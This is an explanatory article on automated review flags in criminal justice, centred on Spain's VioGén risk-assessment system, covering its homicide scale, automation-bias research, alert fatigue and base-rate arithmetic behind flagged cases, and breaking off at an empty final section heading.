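# Automated flags that ask judges and prosecutors to take a closer look

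## What a review flag is and how to tell whether it works

Police forces and courts in many countries use risk assessment systems to estimate the likelihood of a later event, such as a new assault or a missed court date. An official answers a fixed list of questions about the case, and a formula turns the answers into a risk score, which may be a number or a category such as "medium" or "high". Some systems also add a review flag, a yes-or-no mark that calls for closer human examination when the case meets a set condition. In criminal cases, the flag usually goes to a judge or a prosecutor.

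When a woman in Spain reports threats by her former partner, a police officer enters the details into VioGén, the police system for intimate partner violence. If the risk factors point to a raised chance of very serious or lethal violence, VioGén adds an automated notice to the police report that marks the case as one of "special relevance" for the duty judge and the prosecutor. *Instrucción nº 1/2025* (2025), a protocol for Spain's police forces from the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, lists alerting judges and prosecutors to such cases among its aims. The flag is meant to prompt a closer look, often a forensic risk assessment by doctors, psychologists and social workers attached to the court. A judge who orders an assessment may have been about to do so anyway after reading about the threats earlier in the report, and another judge may never read the notice.

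### The parts of a flag

A review flag has four parts, and each can fail independently. The score is an estimate. The threshold is the score that triggers the flag, and setting it is a policy choice because somebody has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each correct flag. The flag is the mark in the file, including its wording and placement. Even an excellent score is of little use if the flag is on page 19, where the recipient may miss it. The recommended response is what the recipient is supposed to do next. Some systems raise the flag on a combination of risk factors instead of a single score, and that combination then serves as the threshold.

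The response a flag recommends is easy to overlook, but data from hospital software suggest it may matter a lot. At an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai, a program checked outpatient and emergency prescriptions throughout 2024 and flagged 123,914 of them. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups the flags by what the doctor had to do about them. When the flag was a reminder that required nothing, 0.99 percent of the prescriptions did not go out. This rose to 54.2 percent when the doctor had to revise the prescription or write down a reason for keeping it, and to 96.91 percent when the program blocked the prescription until the doctor changed it. These figures only suggest that the required response matters, because the hospital did not assign the levels at random and the type of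 problem also made a large difference. Of the prescriptions flagged for a wrong dose or frequency, 67.8 percent did not go out, compared with only 1.7 percent of those flagged for a drug that did not suit the diagnosis.

For courts, the most important difference between responses is whether the flag calls for more information or recommends an outcome. A flag that prompts an expert evaluation leaves the decision open, and when it is wrong, the result is an unnecessary evaluation and a delay. A flag that recommends detention does much more harm when it is wrong and the judge follows it. But a call for an evaluation can also influence the decision. A judge who reads that a case needs a special evaluation also learns that the system rates it as dangerous, and if no evaluator is free until next month, that rating may be all the judge has to go on. Sanz Gallardo (2026) takes up this problem for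 the newest version of VioGén in *IA que sugiere soluciones*. She starts from the distinction between supporting a decision and automating it, and argues that recommendations indirectly but significantly affect the freedom to decide.

### Accuracy, in 1,000 invented cases

Suppose that a system assesses 1,000 cases, that serious violence follows in 20 of them, and that the flags fall as follows.

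| | Violence follows | No violence follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the predicted event happens, here 20 of 1,000, or 2 percent. Sensitivity is the share of violent cases that the system flags, 16 of 20, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of non-violent cases that it does not flag, 882 of 980, or 90 percent. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases in which the violence happens, only 16 of 114, or 14 percent.

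People often find that last number surprising in a tool that is "80 to 90 percent accurate". It follows from the arithmetic:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

When the event is rare, the second term in the bracket is much larger than the first. If the base rate falls from 20 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the same tool's positive predictive value drops below 2 percent. Moving the threshold does not solve this problem. A lower threshold catches more of the violent cases but adds false alarms. If it is so low that the tool flags every case, sensitivity is perfect and the positive predictive value equals the base rate.

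In the bottom row of the table, violence follows in 4 of the 886 unflagged cases, about 1 in 220, compared with 1 in 50 overall. The absence of a flag therefore indicates a lower risk of violence, but those 4 cases still make up a fifth of all the violence in the table.

In a table like this built from real cases, if a judge responds to a flag and prevents an assault, the case goes in the "no violence" column and counts as a false alarm. A flag that changes what judges do will therefore look less accurate than one that everybody ignores.

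### Following a wrong prompt, and missing what no prompt announced

How people respond to a flag is a separate question from how accurate it is. Psychologists have studied this since the 1990s under the name automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated prompt or to miss a problem because no prompt appeared. Acting on a wrong prompt is an error of commission, as when a judge detains a man because of a flag that the rest of the file contradicts. Failing to act because no prompt came is an error of omission, as when a judge skims an unflagged file and misses the strangulation described in paragraph six.

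The founding experiments took place in a flight simulator. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty students each dealt with 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of them had the computer, and Skitka told this group that it was imperfect and that the gauges were always right. The computer failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The computer also gave six prompts that conflicted with the instruments, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

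The same aid improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it, so the experiment is not an argument for scrapping prompts. It shows that a prompt which is usually right shifts errors to the cases where it is wrong or missing. The students did not think the aid was infallible, since they estimated its reliability at about 81 percent when it was 94. Those who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task tended to make more errors of both kinds.

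A follow-up experiment with 144 students tested several remedies, and most failed. Adding a second crew member, telling participants they must verify every prompt, and displaying the word "Verify" next to each prompt all made no difference. Teaching participants about the two errors beforehand reduced the number of wrong prompts they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce the number of events they missed. These results give reason to doubt that a prosecutor will catch what the judge overlooks, since both read the same file with the same flag, or with none. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" partly because it makes training look like the natural cure, when training does not address all the causes.

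Students in a simulator are very different from judges, and later studies disagree about how widely the simulator results apply. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether an offender would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts doing work that fitted their own jobs. That pattern would be encouraging for courts, but *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experiments, includes one in which experts were also affected. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with the help of an AI score. When the score was wrong, the accuracy of the most experienced readers fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.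 Experience gave some protection against accepting a falsely high rating but no apparent protection against omissions. Another study in the review found that users had more trouble noticing a target the AI had missed than noticing a false alarm.

Romeo and Conti also report a study by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc of employment decisions, in which people followed the advice mainly when it matched a stereotype they already held. This is a different failure from deferring to all advice, and arguably a worse one in a courtroom. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is, so there is little basis for applying an estimate from aviation or radiology to a bail hearing.

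Researchers do not agree on where automation bias ends and complacency begins. An influential 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey treated the two as overlapping products of the same lapses of attention. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* draws a distinction that may be more useful to a judge, between people who follow a cue, or the absence of one, without checking evidence within easy reach and people who know of the contrary evidence and follow the cue anyway. Placing the evidence better might help the first group but would do little for the second, who have already read it.

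### Alert fatigue

Too many prompts cause the opposite problem, alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention because most alerts turn out not to matter. Hospitals have measured its visible symptom, the override, which is a human decision that departs from what the flag recommends. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that prescribers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital overrode 98.9 percent of the 101,492 drug allergy alerts that the ordering software raised in 2023.

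A high override rate does not prove carelessness. In 70 percent of those alerts the patient had received the drug before, so many of the overrides were probably sensible. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which the share of overrides that expert assessors judged appropriate ranged from 29.4 to 100 percent. More worryingly, prescribers in Birmingham overrode 98.5 percent of the alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, almost the same share as for the rest. Doctors there told the researchers informally that they expect the alerts and pick any reason from the menu.

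In the invented table, 98 of the 114 flags are false alarms, and people who see that many false alarms tend to start dismissing flags without reading them. Unlike prescribers, judges may never learn how a flagged case turned out, so they could pick up this habit more slowly, or from hearsay.

### A test of effect

A flag works only if the recipient sees it, acts differently because of it, and makes a better decision as a result. It can succeed at some of these steps and fail at others. Judges may read every notice but order only the assessments they would have ordered anyway, or they may order many more assessments that arrive after the hearing. An evaluation also needs a standard for what counts as a better decision. A judge who issued a protection order (in Spain, an order that bars a suspect from approaching or contacting the victim) in every case would probably prevent some violence but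 would also restrict many people who posed no danger.

Comparing violence in flagged and unflagged cases cannot show whether a flag works, because cases are flagged for being more dangerous to begin with. If judges responded so well that they prevented half the violence in the flagged cases in the table, violence would follow in 8 of 114, or 7 percent, still about fifteen times the rate among unflagged cases. A careless reader would conclude that the flag does harm. Comparing what judges ordered can instead make a flag look effective when it isn't. Judges may grant more protection orders in flagged cases because of the weapon and the threats, which set off the flag but which they can also read about in the file.

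Measuring a flag's effect requires comparing similar cases that differ only in whether the judge saw the flag. A randomized trial makes this possible. The system calculates the flag for every case but randomly decides whether to show it to the judge, and researchers compare the cases where the flag was shown with those where it was withheld. Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a trial on this principle with a risk assessment for bail hearings. One weakness of the design is that a judge who has seen a hundred flags may start to apply the same rule without them, which shrinks the measured effect. It is also hard to ask a court to withhold a warning about lethal violence for the sake of an experiment.

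Comparing cases just below and just above the threshold tests the flag without withholding it from any case that qualifies. If the flag appears at 20 points, cases with 19 and 20 points should be nearly alike except for the flag, so a sudden jump in what judges do at 20 points is evidence that the flag caused it. This only works if nothing else changes at 20 points and officials do not alter their answers to push a case over the threshold. The comparison also doesn't measure the flag's effect on cases at 35 points, which may be the ones people care about most. A flag that depends on a combination of factors may have no single threshold to use.

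Both methods have difficulty measuring effects on the worst outcomes because those outcomes are rare. A trial needs about 200 flagged cases in each group to detect a rise from 10 to 20 percent in the share of cases in which judges order an assessment. If 1 in 1,000 flagged cases were followed by a killing and the flag halved that rate, the trial would need about 47,000 flagged cases in each group to detect the change. Both figures come from the standard sample-size formula, with the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect.

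## How Spain's police system flags a case for the judge

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in July 2007 so that police forces, courts, prisons and social services could follow the same cases of violence against women by current or former partners. By January 2025, officers had used it for more than 7.1 million risk assessments of about 831,500 women, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, notes that Catalonia and the Basque Country use their own tools instead of VioGén.

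Suppose that on 1 October a woman in Zaragoza tells a police officer that her former partner, who has never hit her, keeps threatening to kill himself unless she comes back and has spent months accusing her of sleeping with other men.

### From the complaint to a risk level

Before the victim leaves the station, the officer has to complete a form with 35 risk factors, the VPR (*valoración policial del riesgo*, or police risk assessment). The officers' manual, the Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento 2020 VPR5.0-H y VPER4.1* (2020), lists six factors on the history of violence in the relationship, 17 on the aggressor, five on the victim's vulnerability, three on children and four on aggravating circumstances. Many are predictable, such as weapons, forced sex and breaches of earlier court orders. Less obvious factors include the aggressor being under 24, the victim being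 foreign, and the victim having reported other men in the past.

The officer works out the answers on the form from the woman's account and whatever else is available, such as witnesses, medical reports and the man's police record. The officer never hands her the form and, with few exceptions, does not read the questions out. Under the manual's rules for doubtful answers, an attempt to strangle the victim counts as very serious physical violence even if she didn't need a doctor, and the officer must then mark death threats as well. A remark like "I wish I were dead" counts as a suicide threat. An officer who hesitates between two grades of severity should choose the higher one.

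Two police officers told Martínez Garay and her team that the officer has to evaluate practically every factor, and that personal prejudices inevitably play a part. In the Zaragoza case, one officer may mark "exaggerated jealousy" where another sees only a bitter separation. The woman may also be too frightened or ashamed to mention everything that day. This is one reason a forensic risk assessment a few days later can reach a different result even if the police did their job properly.

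VioGén uses the answers to calculate a risk level for new violence of any kind. Until 2025 there were five levels: "not detected" (*no apreciado*), low, medium, high and extreme. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad has since dropped "not detected", partly because the name didn't fit the cases in which assaults followed, some of them serious. This is an official admission that a reassuring label can mislead. A judge who reads "no risk detected" could easily take it to mean that there is no danger. "Low" is an improvement, although a hurried reader could make the same mistake with it.

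The officer may raise the level if something outside the form points to greater danger, but may not lower it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) cites a 2014 study, from the system's early years, in which officers kept the automatic level in 95 percent of cases. The ban on lowering the level prevents officers from correcting false alarms, but it makes sense if a missed killing is much worse than an unnecessary patrol.

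Officers may complete the VioGén form as often as they need to within 72 hours, before the report goes to the judge. This serves a good purpose, because it lets them replace "not known" answers with facts. But an officer who thought a rating was too high could also change the answer to a borderline question, and the judge wouldn't see the change because only the last version enters the file. Anyone comparing cases just below and just above a VioGén threshold would first have to rule this out.

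### From Instruction 4/2019 to Instruction 1/2025

The flags date from March 2019, when Instruction 4/2019 introduced a second calculation for lethal violence and the labels for cases of special relevance and for children at risk. Five more instructions followed, covering foreign victims without legal residence (2019), persistent offenders (2021), victims who refuse or obstruct protection (2022), telling victims about a man's earlier record (2023) and closing cases (2024). Instruction 1/2025, which the Secretary of State for Security signed on 15 January 2025, replaced all of them with a single protocol. It took effect on 30 June 2025, together with a new technical platform, VioGén-2.

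The new platform does not learn from its own results, and its thresholds change only when somebody at the ministry decides to change them. The table compares the 2019 rules, as the Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios explains them in the manual, with the current ones.

| | Instruction 4/2019 | Instruction 1/2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Not detected, low, medium, high, extreme | Low, medium, high, extreme |
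| Officer's power over the level | Raise only | Raise only |
| Level at which police normally close a case without court measures | Not detected, exceptionally low | Low |
| Closing a case when police cannot find the victim | After one month | After three months |
| Closing a case when the victim repeatedly gives up protection and no court measures are in force | At any risk level | At low or medium risk only |

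The last row matters most for flagged cases. Under the old rules, police could stop protecting a woman at high risk if she kept refusing their help and no court measures were in force, but her refusal is no longer enough reason to stop.

### Building the H-scale

The main calculation covers every kind of new violence, from insults to attempted murder, but a man who is likely to threaten his former partner again is not necessarily likely to kill her. *Intimate partner homicide risk assessment by police in Spain* (López-Ossorio, González-Álvarez and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to build a separate homicide score from the answers already on the form, so that officers would not have to do a second assessment. López-Ossorio, a psychologist, has been in charge of VioGén since its early stages, so this is a developer's account of his own tool.

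The study used 2,159 records. Of these, 2,000 were randomly selected complaints from the last quarter of 2016 in which nobody died. The other 159 were killings of women by their partners or former partners between 2006 and 2018, about a fifth of all such killings in the period.

Only 27.6 percent of the women in the homicide group, about 44, had reported the man. The rest had no police form, so trained professionals filled one in afterwards using information from the teams that review these killings. This is a weakness because the professionals knew the woman was dead and could use findings from an investigation, which an officer taking a complaint doesn't have. If a sister told investigators about a suicide threat, it could enter the homicide data, while the same threat in one of the 2,000 ordinary cases might never have been recorded on the form. Such differences could make some factors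 look more dangerous than they are.

To find out which factors distinguished the killings, the team compared the 159 homicides with 600 of the ordinary cases and calculated an odds ratio for each factor. The odds of a factor are the number of cases that have it divided by the number that don't. If 30 of 100 homicides and 10 of 100 ordinary cases had a certain factor, the odds ratio would be 30/70 divided by 10/90, or about 3.9. A ratio of 1 would mean that the factor is equally common in both groups.

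Thirteen of the 35 factors, including four about the victim's circumstances, had a statistically significant link with homicide. Their odds ratios ranged from 1.507 for the aggressor's jealousy to 8.087 for his suicide threats. Physical violence, sexual violence, weapons and earlier complaints did not distinguish the killings from the other cases, so they add nothing to the H-scale.

That result is surprising for a homicide scale. López-Ossorio and colleagues suggest that it reflects the mix of killings in their sample. Many followed no reported violence, and 22 percent ended with the killer's suicide. The comparison group may matter just as much, because women usually go to the police after something serious has happened. If violence is common in both groups, it cannot distinguish them. A beating can still signal danger, and the form used for the main calculation still includes physical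 violence.

The team first tried to put the new weights into the main formula, but whatever improved the prediction of homicide worsened the prediction of repeat violence, and the reverse. They therefore kept two calculations. A statistical model with only six of the factors did about as well as all 13, but they built the scale from the 13. The score is a simple sum:

H = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₃x₁₃

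Here each w is a factor's odds ratio, and each x is 1 if the officer marks the factor as present and 0 if not. A total of up to 3.232 is low, one above 3.232 and up to 12.883 is medium, and anything higher is high. The team chose cut-offs that gave more false alarms but missed fewer killings. In the validation sample, 84 percent of the homicides scored above the low band.

That validation seems to have been only partly independent. The samples for developing and validating the scale held 936 and 623 records, 1,559 in total, which is exactly the number left if the 600 ordinary cases from the first step are removed and all 159 homicides are kept. The homicides used to test the scale therefore seem to be among those used to set its weights, and a scale usually does better on such cases than on new ones.

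Adding odds ratios is also unusual, because they normally multiply. If two independent factors have ratios of 3 and 4, a case with both has 12 times the odds, and the sum, 7, doesn't measure the odds. An H-score is best understood as a number of points for ranking cases. Adding gives several moderate factors too little weight compared with one strong factor. Three factors with a ratio of 2.7 each would add up to 8.1 points, about the same as suicide threats alone, although their product is almost 20. Multiplying would have given combinations of factors too much weight, because some of the factors overlap and would count more than once.

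### The Zaragoza case on the published scale

If the officer marks only suicide threats and jealousy out of the 13 factors, the score is 8.087 + 1.507 = 9.594, which is in the medium band. The case would need over 3.289 more points to reach the high band. No single factor can put a case in the high band, since the heaviest is worth 8.087. Any three factors lift a case out of the low band.

If the woman does not mention the suicide threats, the score falls to 1.507, well inside the low band, although the man is as dangerous as before. The same probably happens if the officer answers "not known". The study recorded each factor as either present or absent, so an unknown answer presumably adds no points. A low score can therefore mean that the police checked and found few risk factors, or that they did not get the information.

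The real system might score this case differently, because the formula in use is not public. López-Ossorio declined to give AlgorithmWatch the exact formula for the main score or to explain how his team built the H-scale. The 2021 paper later explained much of how the H-scale was built, but it describes a scale from a research study, and the ministry may have changed the weights or cut-offs since. In the 2020 manual, the Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios urged caution about the validation results and promised to keep monitoring the scale and adjust it where necessary.

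The paper's text also omits the rule connecting the two calculations, including which H-scale band moves a case to which risk level, or which one triggers the flag. In Instruction 1/2025, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad defines a case of special relevance by a "specific combination" of indicators, but does not list them or name the H-scale. A defence lawyer could therefore read all 35 answers in a client's case and still be unable to reproduce the result.

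### What a flag sets off

The second calculation, the H-scale, can raise the risk level without any action by the officer. According to the Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, it reassesses cases that the main calculation rated medium or below and raises those with signs of lethal risk to medium or high. López-Ossorio told AlgorithmWatch that the number of high-risk cases almost doubled under the new 2019 protocol and that extreme cases also rose. The H-scale can hardly explain the rise in extreme cases, since it does not raise any case to that level, so the revised main form may also have contributed.

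The label of special relevance is separate from the risk level, so two women may both be at medium risk while only one has the label. The label appears in VioGén's file on the case and in the automated notice. Under Instruction 1/2025, the notice warns of a possible risk to the victim's life and recommends further evaluation on the judicial side "and other urgent measures". The Instruction does not specify those measures in its description of the notice, so a judge who receives one has to decide alone what to do until an expert evaluates the case.

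The notice comes with VioGén's report to the court, which always includes the risk level and the list of risk factors, each marked yes, no or not known. Even without the flag, the judge in Zaragoza could therefore see "suicide threats: yes", but might not realise that this answer has more weight than any other on the published homicide scale. The flag is probably most useful for drawing the judge's attention to that.

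VioGén can add two other notices. One appears when a combination of factors suggests that the violence could extend to children in the victim's care, and it recommends a forensic assessment of the children and of the other people involved in the case or the family. This notice existed by 2019. In September 2018, a man in Castellón killed his two daughters after the police had rated the risk in the case as low. The mother's lawyer told AlgorithmWatch that the forms took proper account of children only after the killings.

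The other notice identifies a persistent offender, a man who continues to commit violence after other women have reported him or a court has convicted him. A complaint is enough, although the case can be deleted from the system after a final acquittal. The notice is only partly automatic, because VioGén supplies a general explanation of the dangers such men pose and the officer has to add details specific to the man. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad describes the notice as information for the judge and prosecutor about his record, and does not recommend a forensic assessment with it, as it does with the other two.

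A flag also changes what the police do, whatever the judge decides. Officers must clearly explain the danger to the victim. In flagged medium-risk cases, they must ask the prosecutor's office for electronic monitoring of the man, which they otherwise request only from high risk upwards. If he is also a persistent offender, they must reassess his other victims with active cases and contact those whose cases the police closed less than 90 days earlier. These duties make the notice's effect on courts harder to measure, because if flagged women are safer than similar women without a flag, the police response may be the reason.

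### The seven-day wait

After the first rating, the police reassess the case with a second form, the VPER, to track how the risk develops. The form includes factors in the man's favour, such as remorse or keeping his distance from the victim. For cases at medium risk or above, the police normally do the first reassessment after the court has dealt with the request for a protection order, and no later than 15 days after the original assessment.

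In cases of special relevance at medium or high risk, the police must also wait at least seven days before the first reassessment. If the Zaragoza case has this label, they could not reassess it before 8 October. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad gives two reasons for the wait. The first is to prevent the risk level, and the protection that depends on it, from dropping suddenly during a critical period. This seems wise, since a man may behave well for three days after a night in a cell.

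The second reason for the week is to give the judge time to decide whether to order a forensic risk assessment, the experts time to carry it out, and the police time to learn the result. That is a lot to fit into seven days, and the rule doesn't make the police wait longer if the experts haven't finished. On 8 October the police may reassess the woman in Zaragoza without the expert opinion that the notice recommended.

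Extreme-risk cases are exempt from the minimum wait, so specialised officers may bring the reassessment forward once they have the immediate danger under control, for instance because the man is under arrest. A premature drop in protection would be most dangerous in these cases, but they also bring the heaviest measures, including permanent in-person police protection for the victim. Later reassessments follow within 72 hours at extreme risk, seven days at high risk and 30 days at medium risk.

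If a later assessment no longer triggers the label, VioGén still keeps a record of the label for the police. A case that had the label at any time in the past year must also spend at least three months under supervision before the police can close it in the ordinary way, and they may extend this period twice, by three months each time. However, the police send the judge and prosecutor the result of a reassessment only if the risk level has gone up. Courts and prosecutors can check VioGén themselves, but if nobody does, the notice of 1 October stays unchanged in the court file, even if the police have since lowered the case to low risk.

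## How many flagged cases end in a killing

The automated notice warns the judge of a possible risk to the victim's life. The size of that risk depends on how often flagged cases end in a killing, which is far less often than a quick reading of the developers' accuracy figures suggests.

### Where the 19 percent comes from

López-Ossorio and colleagues validated the H-scale, the points score for lethal violence, on 623 cases, 63 of which were killings. The counts in the table follow from the percentages they published.

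| H-scale band | Cases | Killings | Share that were killings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 349 | 10 | 2.9% |
| Medium | 195 | 23 | 11.8% |
| High | 79 | 30 | 38.0% |
| Total | 623 | 63 | 10.1% |

A score in the medium or high band of the scale counts here as a warning. Of the 274 cases with a warning, 53 ended in a killing, a positive predictive value of 19 percent. The scale gave a warning in 53 of the 63 cases that ended in a killing (a sensitivity of 84 percent) and no warning in 339 of the 560 other cases (a specificity of 60 percent). Nobody died in 97 percent of the cases without a warning (the negative predictive value).

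The 19 percent positive predictive value applies only to a population in which one case in ten is a killing. The researchers set that proportion when they built the sample, which is a sensible way to study a rare event. But a judge could easily misread the figure to mean that almost one flagged man in five will kill.

The main VioGén calculation has a positive predictive value of 17 percent for new violence of any kind. That is close to what police can expect in practice, because López-Ossorio and colleagues put repeat violence at about 15 percent within a year. The H-scale ranks cases better, but it predicts a much rarer event. A randomly chosen killing scores higher on the H-scale than a randomly chosen ordinary case about 80 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for repeat violence on the main calculation.

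Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues, a team from two universities in Valencia, give rates for 2015 to 2021 that range from 0.01 percent of cases at the lowest risk level to 0.05 percent at medium risk or above. That is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2,000. For illustration, take a base rate of 1 in 5,000 and keep the published sensitivity and specificity:

positive predictive value = (0.84 × 0.0002) ÷ [(0.84 × 0.0002) + (0.40 × 0.9998)] ≈ 0.00042

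About 1 in 2,400 flagged cases would end in a killing. Of 100,000 cases, 20 would end in a killing. The scale would flag about 17 of those 20, along with about 40,000 cases in which nobody dies. A flagged case would be roughly twice as likely to end in a killing as the average case, and about eight times as likely as an unflagged one.

The negative predictive value also rises, from 97 percent to more than 99.99 percent. That is only slightly better than a system that never gave a warning, which would score 99.98 percent because killings are so rare.

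### How many cases have the flag now

Spain had 12,711 active cases of special relevance on 31 May 2026, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Datos estadísticos* (2026), up from 12,100 seven months earlier, according to its *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025). By May, police had assessed more of the active cases under the rules that include the flag, and the flagged share of the cases assessed under those rules had stayed just under 13 percent, so the rise does not show that men have become more dangerous.

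| Risk level, 31 May 2026 | Active cases | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 87,005 | 0 | 0% |
| Medium | 14,736 | 11,574 | 79% |
| High | 1,168 | 1,109 | 95% |
| Extreme | 28 | 28 | 100% |
| Total | 102,937 | 12,711 | 12% |

The flag can appear only at medium risk or above, and four in five cases at those levels have it. A judge who knows that a case is high-risk therefore learns almost nothing more from the flag. Researchers also have few unflagged cases to compare with flagged ones, because only 59 high-risk cases in the country had no flag.

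The counts also suggest that the flag doesn't use the cut-off behind the published accuracy figures. With that cut-off, the H-scale gave a warning in about 40 percent of the ordinary cases in the validation sample. The high band alone included about 9 percent of them, much closer to the 13 percent flagged in practice. Martínez Garay also says the label appears when the H-scale finds a high risk of homicide. The comparison is rough, because police close low-risk cases sooner and the formula in use may differ from the published one.

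If the flag does correspond to the high band, it would have caught only 30 of the 63 killings in the validation sample, or 48 percent rather than 84 percent. But the band's specificity was 91 percent, so at a base rate of 1 in 5,000, about 1 in 920 flagged cases would end in a killing.

### The 846-to-1 argument

Martínez Garay and her colleagues in Valencia asked what a court could reasonably do with a flag like this, starting from the number of deaths. Between 2014 and 2023, men in Spain killed an average of about 53 partners or former partners a year. Only about 30 percent of these women, roughly 16 a year, had made an earlier complaint. With a sensitivity of about 80 percent, the H-scale would at best identify 13 of those 16 as cases of special relevance.

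From January to September 2024, such cases averaged 10,956 a month, which the team rounded to 11,000. If courts jailed every flagged man before trial, they would detain 11,000 men to prevent 13 killings, or 846 men for each killing. Even if all 53 women had complained, the ratio would be 262 to 1. That ratio is too low, because it adds the missing victims but not the other women who would also have come forward, many of whose cases would have the flag.

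Martínez Garay and colleagues conclude that the same flag can justify more police protection but not automatic pretrial detention. A mistaken detention takes away a man's freedom, whereas a mistaken patrol only uses some police time. They add that expecting VioGén, or any other algorithm, to end these killings altogether is unreasonable and discredits a tool that seems to work reasonably well.

One weakness of the ratio is that it compares the 10,956 flagged cases open at one time with 13 deaths over a year. To prevent all those deaths, courts would have to keep about 11,000 men in jail throughout the year, so 846 is better understood as the number of years in custody for each killing prevented. The number of men jailed depends on how long a case keeps the flag. If it lasts six months, about 22,000 men would pass through jail in a year, or roughly 1,700 for each killing prevented. If it lasts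 two years, the figure is about 420 men, each jailed for two years.

The ministry's bulletins include a total of cases that have had the flag at some point since March 2019, but this total can't be used to work out how quickly cases gain and lose the flag. It fell from 58,408 in October 2025 to 58,372 in May 2026, whereas a plain running count would have gone up.

The estimate of 13 killings is also shaky. It takes the sensitivity from the validation sample, in which most of the women who died had never complained, and applies it to women who had. If the flag corresponds to the high band, it would identify about 8 of the 16 killings, and the ratio would rise to about 1,400 to 1. Some of the 16 women may also have died long after the police closed their cases, so detaining the men in active cases would not have saved them.

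The count also leaves out killings that were prevented. If police protection already prevents half of the killings in flagged cases, then without it 26 of the 11,000 cases would end in death instead of 13. This does little to strengthen the case for detention, because jail would be added to the existing protection and could only prevent the killings that protection fails to stop.

A better objection from defenders of detention is that the ratio counts only deaths. Custody also keeps a man from stabbing or strangling a former partner who would have survived, and counting such attacks would lower the ratio, perhaps by a lot.

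Even if all 53 women had complained and the flag had identified every one of them, with no additional flagged cases, automatic detention would still mean more than 200 years in custody for each killing prevented. The argument against it therefore seems to hold, unless custody would also prevent a great many near-fatal attacks in flagged cases. A judge may still be right to detain a particular flagged man, because the judge may have evidence that the flag does not reflect, for example that the man bought a knife the day before.

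The other half of the conclusion, that police protection is unproblematic if there are enough resources, is now weaker. The Valencia team was writing about the version of VioGén in force until 2024. Police must now request electronic monitoring in flagged medium-risk cases, which make up 91 percent of all flagged cases. Monitoring is far less severe than jail, but it restricts the man as well as protecting the woman.

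The ratio is no better when calculated from more recent deaths. Men killed 48 partners or former partners in 2025, according to the Ministerio de Igualdad's *Principales datos Diciembre 2025* (2025), and 26 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Principales datos Junio 2026* (2026). If about 30 percent of the women killed had complained, as in the earlier decade, the same method applied to the latest stock of flagged cases gives a ratio of between 1,000 and 1,100 to 1. That would mean only about 15 such deaths a year, so chance alone could raise or lower the ratio by a quarter.

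### Why the designers accepted so many false alarms

López-Ossorio and colleagues saw the H-scale as a screening tool and argued that frontline professionals need to detect as many dangerous cases as possible. They thought police capacity limited how many false alarms were acceptable, since a scale with very low specificity would leave too little protection for each case. They compared their result with the DA-5, a short American questionnaire with the same aim, which has a sensitivity of 86 percent and a specificity of 56 percent.

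They also warned that in court, where decisions have serious consequences for defendants, assessments should pay more attention to specificity. They described the tool as calibrated for police work and suggested that the justice system might benefit from recalibrating it. They planned for forensic professionals to carry out a second assessment while the police managed the risk, but a judge may have to decide on a protection order or detention before the result arrives.

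### What this means for a request to evaluate

The 846-to-1 ratio is a much weaker objection to a flag that only prompts a request for an expert evaluation. If each evaluation took a forensic team two days, one team would need about 1,700 working days, or almost eight years, to evaluate the 846 flagged cases for each one that would end in a killing. A society might well consider that worthwhile, especially as the evaluations would also uncover danger short of murder. But without enough teams, requesting an evaluation in every flagged case would put the woman in the greatest danger in the same queue as hundreds of others.

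The base-rate problem remains even after an expert evaluation. Experts would be remarkably accurate if they recognised 90 percent of future killers and correctly cleared 90 percent of the other men. But if 1 flagged case in 846 would end in a killing, only about 1 in 95 of the men they called dangerous would kill. Even this figure assumes that the experts' mistakes are independent of the flag's, when both may depend on the same woman's account. An expert opinion can give the judge reasons, details and a plan for protecting the victim, but it can't show that a killing is likely in the ordinary sense of the word.

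Judges will also find it hard to learn from experience how much weight to give the notice. At 1 in 846, a judge with 100 flagged cases a year would see one end in a killing about every eight years. In between, she would see hundreds in which nobody died, whether or not she had ordered an evaluation.

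## What Spanish judges and prosecutors do with a flagged case

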